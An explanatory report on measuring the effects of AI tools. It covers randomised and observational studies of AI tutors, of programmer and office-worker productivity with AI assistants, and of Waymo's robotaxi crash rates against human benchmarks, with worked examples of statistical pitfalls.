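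Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tool on Student Performance* (2026), compared sections of the same course and found that students with access to the AI assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower. When the analysis also included courses matched only with similar courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The abstract published in October, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 figure for grades.

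In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant ever tried it, a figure missing from the abstract. About 40% of those who tried it had only one session. The assistant gave students answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with it in tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer.

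### Being offered a tutor and using one

These trials compare students who were offered a tutor with students who were not, whether or not they used it. If a share p of students use the tool, its effect on them is u, and the effect of the offer on everyone else is n, then

effect of the offer = p × u + (1 − p) × n.

Suppose offering students an AI tutor raises their scores by 0.02 standard deviations on average, and 10% of them use it. If the offer does nothing for the other 90%, the effect on users is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. But if the teacher spends class time helping people log in, and this lowers each non-user's score by 0.01, the effect on users must be 0.29 to produce the same average. If the tutor instead frees the teacher to help the non-users, and each gains 0.01, the effect on users is only 0.11. When few students use a tool, even a tiny effect on the rest greatly changes the estimate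 for users.

The table makes the same division for the three trials, assuming each time that students outside the stated share gained or lost nothing.

| Trial | Share counted as users | Effect of the offer | Implied effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 69% (12 hours or more with Gemini) | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| Tennessee, second year | 61% (in remedial sessions) | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Maryland, all courses | 15% (tried the assistant at least once) | −0.29 | −1.9 |

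For Sierra Leone, Google reports almost the same figure, 0.38, as the benefit of completing 12 hours. That is correct only if students who did 11 hours gained nothing. Google also estimated that each hour added 0.016 standard deviations, which makes 12 hours worth about 0.19, half the reported benefit. The first calculation attributes the whole gain to reaching 12 hours, although many classes did well over 12.

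The Tennessee figure, 0.14, is the effect of attending the sessions, not of using Khanmigo. Students left the sessions when their scores improved, and the calculation assumes that they kept no benefit after leaving. Oreopoulos and Low point out that 0.14 is too high if students remembered what they had learned. Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, nevertheless wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wanted to "anchor on" 0.14.

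The Maryland figure is hard to believe. A loss of 1.9 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the third percentile, and many of the users had opened the assistant only once. Perhaps its presence affected students who never used it, for example by suggesting that the university approved of AI, so that they relied more on other chatbots. Differences between instructors could also explain part of the result, since with 15 in each group, chance could easily have put more of the strict markers in one. The trial gives Maryland good reason not to assume that the assistant helps, but it is weak evidence that using it does harm.

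A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs to know the effect of offering it to students, whether or not they use it, because the school also pays for those who ignore it. The effect of using the tutor matters if the school can persuade more students to use it, though reluctant students may benefit less than keen ones. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes from existing evaluations that human oversight increased engagement with AI tutors but not achievement.

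### Better practice and worse exams

An AI tutor can improve students' work while they have it but leave them worse prepared for the exam. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with a version of GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

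Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the third group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math* (Ramirez, 2026) combines the practice gain from the hint-giving version with the exam loss from the ordinary chatbot. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions a success, although neither improved exam results. Proxy measures in medicine can mislead in the same way.

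Restricting an AI tutor doesn't always improve learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomised 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read the textbook on their own first. That restriction delayed the tutor's help, whereas the one in Turkey changed the kind of help students got.

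The timing of the test matters too. Oreopoulos and Low describe a Harvard trial in which students learned roughly twice as much physics from an AI tutor as from a well-designed class. The test came immediately after the lesson, so it could not measure how much they would remember by the end of term.

### AI that advises the tutor or teacher

Another approach is to give the AI to the person teaching. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online maths session. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 students at nine schools that received federal funding to support low-income families. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Tutor CoPilot* reports that students were four percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic if their tutor had access to the system. The gain was up to nine points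 for students with lower-rated tutors.

This design avoids the problem of students who never ask for help, because the tutor is already talking to them. However, the outcome measured was mastery of the lesson's topic, and a student who masters a topic with a tutor may still fail to recall it in an exam months later.

Giving AI to teachers can also backfire. FutureEd reports on a randomised trial of an assistant that helped teachers write lesson plans, materials and feedback. Students whose teachers had the assistant felt less motivated, and those with initially weaker teachers scored lower in final exams. Tutor CoPilot, by contrast, helped the students of weaker tutors most. This may be because Tutor CoPilot advises tutors who still have to do the teaching, while the assistant let teachers hand over part of their work. Alp Sungu, who led the trial of the assistant, suspects that teachers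 used it as a crutch.

### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The estimated gain in Sierra Leone is four times the yearly gain in Tennessee, but both estimates are uncertain. If the true effects were equal, a gap this wide would still appear in about one in nine pairs of trials. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Maryland and the trial at 19 universities. Instructors at the 19 universities had designed what the AI would do in their courses, while most instructors in Maryland left the assistant on its default setting.

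The comparison groups also differed. In Sierra Leone, students without Gemini had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. In Tennessee, many students without Khanmigo had maths software that adapted to their level, so an equally good tutor would have had less room to improve on it. In a Taiwanese trial of programming students, both groups had the same AI tutor and only the order of the problems differed (The Hechinger Report). The result shows the value of personalising that order, but not whether the students would have learned as much without AI.

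### What districts usually consult

A school district doesn't need a study to count how many students logged on. Khanmigo did very well by that measure, since nearly every student in Tennessee had tried it. Minutes of use are more informative, because they can show that a tool is doing very little. LA School Report describes an AI tutoring programme that expected students to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Heavy use, however, cannot show that a tool works, as the Turkish students' practice scores demonstrated.

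Vendors often compare frequent users with everyone else. Macmillan Learning studied 72 courses at 36 institutions to see whether students who regularly used its AI tutor got better grades. The company told readers that ethical approval meant reviewers had found the study's design credible. Ethics boards mainly protect participants, and their approval does not make frequent users comparable with other students. Nectir's *How Los Angeles Pacific University Increased Student GPA by 7.5% (Peer-Reviewed Study)* describes research focused on how students used its assistant.

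Comparing frequent users of an AI tutor with other students can show a benefit even when the tutor has no effect. For example, a school might have 1,000 students, of whom 200 are highly motivated and gain 10 points over the year, while the other 800 gain 5. If half of the motivated students and 5% of the rest use the tutor often, the 140 frequent users gain 8.6 points on average and the other 860 gain 5.6. The vendor can then truthfully report that frequent users gained about three points more.

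Policy advice sometimes relies on the same kind of evidence. Third Way's *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* cites a study of the maths program DreamBox in which students who used it for 20 minutes a week gained 2.5 points and those who used it for an hour gained 7.5. The students who used it for longer may well have differed in other ways that affected their gains.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay, who reported on both studies, warned that the keener students might have done better anyway. The organisation that commissioned the work hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

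Usage statistics for Goblins also depend heavily on the threshold. Half of the students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. That is close to what education researchers call the five-percent problem, in which only about 5% of students use a program as intended. A vendor who reports results only for those students excludes about 95% of the total.

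### How a school could test a tutor

Schools can run useful trials themselves. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes short trials led by practitioners, in which students preparing for GCSE science exams revised either with an AI tutor called Medly or in their usual way. The Medly group scored 2.6 marks higher, or 0.33 standard deviations. But only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second, and the dropout rate was higher in the control group (33%) than in the Medly group (28%). If the students who left differed between the groups, the result could be biased in either direction. Using an exam that students have to take anyway would avoid most of this dropout.

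A single school can detect only large effects. When the outcome is a test score measured in standard deviations, the sample-size rule becomes n ≈ 16/d², so detecting an effect of 0.4 takes about 100 students in each group. Detecting a gain of 0.06, as in Tennessee, takes about 4,400 in each group, and more if whole classes are assigned to groups instead of individual students.

Adjusting for students' earlier test scores lets a school detect considerably smaller effects, because those scores explain much of the difference between students. If earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the school with 100 students in each group can detect an effect of about 0.24 instead of 0.4. In the Tennessee trial, this adjustment shrank the margin of error by more than half, about as much as making the trial six times larger would have. Most schools already have these scores, just as Wisconsin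 already had the records needed to evaluate its dropout predictions.

A district that can't afford licences for everyone in the first year could randomly choose which grades in each school get them. If it wants to know whether the AI is worth paying for, it could give some grades the same exercises without the chatbot.

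## AI assistants for programmers and office workers

Employers who buy AI assistants often judge them by asking staff how much time they save. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI but believed it had made them faster. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for a second trial. Most estimates of how much time office workers save also come from the workers themselves.

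### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

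Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined the tasks before the draw, they could not inflate the results by splitting the same work into more pieces when they used AI.

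In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, and they themselves recorded the hours used to calculate the 19% figure. But they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

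Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster. Physicians with AI scribes likewise reported a lighter workload even where they saved little time.

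Developers using AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a company that counted lines of code would have reached the wrong conclusion.

The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues expected that better tools could reverse it and that AI might already help with new projects or unfamiliar code.

### When developers will not work without AI

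METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February 2026 account of the trial, METR (2026) gave these estimates:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
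| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR described the middle result as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Perhaps for that reason, the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) states that the estimate for the original developers was essentially unchanged.

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

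Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and two take one hour each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

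Some developers also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of them. If people mainly abandon the tasks that would take longest without AI, the tasks they do complete make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR judged that these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up. Some developers also could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an AI agent was busy.

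### The newest estimates for programmers

Later estimates of the speed-up are much larger, but they don't come from randomised trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question.

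The respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. The two studies covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR had reasons to suspect that the respondents had exaggerated. Seven people gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. When it reviewed a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey about AI use, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

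Another method is to reconstruct the missing comparison from records. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity (METR (2026)). The research organisation Epoch AI, which also used language models to estimate how long work would have taken without AI, says such figures run high because engineers without AI would have built less, or something else, rather than the same things by hand.

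Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Not all of his colleagues agree, and he assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Developers in the first trial wrote more code with AI but took longer to finish.

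AI very probably speeds up most programmers in 2026. The tools have improved a great deal, and programmers increasingly refuse to work without them, even when paid to. But nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the gain. The latest randomised estimates, time savings of 4% and 18%, are for late-2025 tools and are probably too low, while the survey's threefold gain is probably too high.

### The UK government's 26 minutes

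The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Twelve public bodies gave it to 20,000 staff from October to December 2024. Near the end of the trial, a survey asked users how much time they saved on an average day, with options from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts averaged 7,115 responses, using the midpoint of each range and counting more than an hour as 60 minutes.

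No one without Copilot took part in the survey, and the analysts had no measurements of how long tasks took. The roughly 13,000 licence holders who did not respond may have found Copilot less useful. In the extreme case that they saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 would be about nine minutes. The report cautions that the savings are self-reported, but it also scales them up to 13 working days a year.

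*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers one of the 12 bodies in more detail. The department asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, and analysed 300 of the diaries. For each task, staff noted how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. They also noted whether they used the output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If they discarded the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

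| Task | Average hours saved, from the diaries | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times staff reported it gives a rough total. For each person who kept a diary, this is nearly an hour a day before the corrections and about 25 minutes afterwards. The corrections may go too far, since a task that someone does only because of Copilot can still be worth something. The corrected total is close to the 26 minutes in the larger survey, but this does not confirm either figure, because both depend on users' guesses about working without Copilot.

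The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The Copilot group summarised reports in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the other group, and did it better. They finished presentations sooner but less accurately. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and worse, although people keeping diaries had reported saving time on it. So few people took part that differences in skill could explain any of these results.

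The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though it had collected little data on the question. Six colleagues without Copilot told interviewers that they had noticed no improvement in the output of those who had it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without. After adjusting for job, grade, enthusiasm for AI and other differences, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and the department had no baseline. The department measured enthusiasm for AI only after staff had used Copilot for months, which could have changed how enthusiastic they were. The outcomes were still the staff's own estimates.

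### Random licences and software logs

Microsoft's own researchers had already run a much stronger test, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). When Copilot was new, each company could buy only 300 licences, and the researchers persuaded 66 large firms to each assign at least 50 of theirs by lottery. Each firm recruited at least two workers for each licence in the lottery, and those who missed out became the comparison group. The study covered 7,137 workers for six months and measured their activity from Microsoft's software logs, so it did not rely on estimates.

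Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than workers who weren't. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week. This estimate, like the one for 12 hours of Gemini use in Sierra Leone, assumes that lighter users gained nothing.

Copilot users did not spend less time in meetings, although summarising meetings was the tool's most popular use. They also did not write significantly more documents. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that they replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, so they had not saved time by ignoring messages.

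The logs recorded how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote or how good it was. Dillon and colleagues could therefore show that Copilot freed up time, but not that the firms got more or better work out of it.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours. They used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

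Two years after the release, chatbot use had made no detectable difference to pay or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change how many people they employed or what they spent on wages.

Workers chose whether to use chatbots, so the comparison is valid only if users and non-users would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The data end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. A worker can also produce more without earning more or going home earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms that adopted chatbots sold more. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

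### From a faster task to a firm's output

The value of saved time depends on how the worker uses it. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) describes an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, at one hour each. If AI halves the time needed for code and the engineer still spends four hours on code and four on documents, the day's output becomes four documents and eight pieces of code.

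The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, provided that the engineer divides the day sensibly:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.

If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pieces of code), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

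The three measures differ more as AI gets better at some tasks but not others. If a piece of code that used to take five hours now takes one, the gain in speed is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while value rises by 124%. The engineer can truthfully say that AI makes the work three times as fast, although its value has little more than doubled. This may be why the people METR surveyed reported a larger gain in speed than in value. They may use AI partly for work they would never have thought worth the time before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

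Even when one person does more valuable work, the firm may still not produce more. Suppose a team writes 20 changes to its software each week and senior colleagues have time to review 20. If AI raises the number written to 30, the team still releases 20, and ten more pile up every week. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose individual output had risen by May 2026. Code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. The data show changes over time with no comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause, but the changes are what one would expect if the bottleneck had moved from writing code to checking it.

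Workers may also keep some of the benefit for themselves. Some civil servants at the Department for Business and Trade used the time they saved to attend training or take a walk at lunchtime. Such benefits can be a good reason to buy an assistant, but they will not show up in the department's output. The same may happen in companies, which could partly explain why only 37% of those in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on operating profit.

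### Keeping a comparison group

An employer that cannot issue all its licences at once can choose at random who gets them first. The British bodies issued many of their licences during October 2024. If the order had been random and the last groups had waited until December, the government could have compared staff who had Copilot with staff who were still waiting for it.

The Department for Business and Trade came close to running a randomised trial. It assigned about 300 of its 1,000 licences at random, to make the users more representative of its staff. It could have compared those users with 300 randomly chosen colleagues without licences. By the sample-size rule, that comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in any outcome it recorded for both groups.

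A larger employer could learn more. Suppose a company gives an assistant to a random half of its 1,000 insurance claims processors in January and to the rest in April, then compares how many claims each half settled correctly from January to March. If the number varies between workers by about 30% of the average, the company can reliably detect a difference of about 5%. If it also adjusts for each worker's output in the previous year, and that output has a correlation of 0.8 with output during the trial, it can detect about 3%. Where colleagues depend on one another's work, as programmers do when they review code, the company should randomise whole teams instead.

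Staff waiting for access to an assistant may use a free chatbot, and some workers in the Microsoft study's comparison group obtained Copilot licences. An employer can limit this by keeping the delay short and checking licence records.

The method works best before people depend on the tool. For programmers it may be too late, and METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. A company whose programmers will not give up AI can still measure what the next version adds by randomising who gets it first.

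## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes its cars' crash record alongside a comparison with human drivers. Few buyers of AI assistants publish a comparable measure. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The estimate holds up well against most objections, but it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways because of a danger that the estimate could not have shown.

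### How Waymo builds the estimate

Waymo must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo divides the number of its cars involved in these crashes by the miles its fleet drove without a human driver. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside its cars.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles travelled in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so Waymo weights each area in the benchmark by that area's share of Waymo's own driving.

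Human drivers do not report every crash. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards:

human benchmark = recorded rate / (1 − 0.32).

The benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 1,023 crashes for human drivers and 182 for Waymo. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance.

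Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and the reduction is also 82%. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes instead of 58. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report in time, so the true number may be slightly higher.

Both rates count vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes. The average crash on US roads involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high as it should relative to the human rate. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records omit untouched vehicles too. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes any crash that a Waymo car caused without being hit.

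### Checks from outside the company

The first estimates came from very little data. Waymo (2023) announced 85% fewer injury crashes over 7 million miles, and the published paper put the reduction at 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, or about three crashes in total. By January 2025 the cars had driven 56.7 million miles, enough for the same team to compare types of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and no type of crash that was significantly more common with Waymo.

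Both papers passed peer review, but Waymo employees wrote them, much as PredPol's founders helped write the study of its police software. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list, mileage and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the calculation or change its assumptions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, ran its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates from the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own, although IIHS also had to rely on the company's mileage data.

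| Location | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin result from IIHS comes from a small sample. The gap between 90% and 35% in San Francisco is harder to explain, even though the two analyses count different crashes in different years. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is close to its rate in Phoenix, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo acknowledges that the share of crashes people fail to report may vary between cities, so a national correction could be wrong for any one city. An error in San Francisco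 would matter because the city accounts for more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A careful driver may therefore want to know whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that its benchmark measures the change from how people drive now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive in these cities.

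Suppose impaired drivers account for a third of human injury crashes but hardly any of the miles. Excluding them would lower the human benchmark to about 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Those figures imply that people driving recent models have about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

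Allowing for all these doubts at once still leaves a difference. If Waymo dropped its correction for unreported crashes, removed impaired drivers from the benchmark and lowered it by another fifth for newer cars, the human rate would be about 1.4 per million miles, twice Waymo's. The original benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference. A comparison without randomisation is therefore more convincing here than in the hospital studies, where a slight mismatch between groups could produce the whole effect.

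Many passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber, so professional drivers may be a better comparison. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but those of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, crashed much more often.

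Other passengers would have walked or taken a train, so their rides add cars to the road. At the rates in the table, Waymo would cause a net increase in injury crashes only if its cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Deaths, weather and new software

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, for example, they would average about 2.7 over Waymo's total distance. A fleet with the same rate would have a 7% chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

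The company has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are poor evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because they recreate crashes that people caused.

The cities in the comparison get little snow, so the result may not apply to places with hard winters. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Crashes are more common late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's advantage if it does an unusually large share of its driving then.

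Robotaxis also spend part of their time empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. This can't explain the airbag result, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not the car has passengers.

Waymo has changed its software repeatedly over the miles counted, so the average includes versions no longer in use. Waymo also reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, which it reached in December 2025, and it has since driven another 100 million. Because the average has stayed the same, the reduction over those newer miles must also have been about 82%, provided that the method and the benchmark did not change much. A fault introduced last month could still be far too recent to show in the average.

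### What happened on the freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

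The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. The second recall addressed the cars' failure to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November, one of the two faults still had no fix.

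None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Even if freeways had been included, the closed-lane incidents would have been hard to see in the figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. If one of those cars had hit and injured a road worker, Waymo's total would have risen from 182 injury crashes to 183, and the reduction would still have been 82%.

An average also hides how one fault can affect a whole fleet. A person who misreads a closed lane makes that mistake alone, but thousands of cars running the same software can all make it. The DMV had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, although it could not compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes. Police crash records don't show how often people do so without hitting anything.

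School buses pose a similar problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed the fix. The fix may still have made such incidents rarer per mile, because Waymo was driving far more by then.

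Robotaxis can also do harm without a crash or a near miss. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delays like this rarely appear in the federal crash data, even if they harm a patient.

### Why this comparison was possible

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report their crashes, and NHTSA introduced a national requirement in 2021. Without these rules, outsiders would have to trust each company to count its own crashes. Companies may report crashes more fully than ordinary drivers do because breaking the rules could damage their business.

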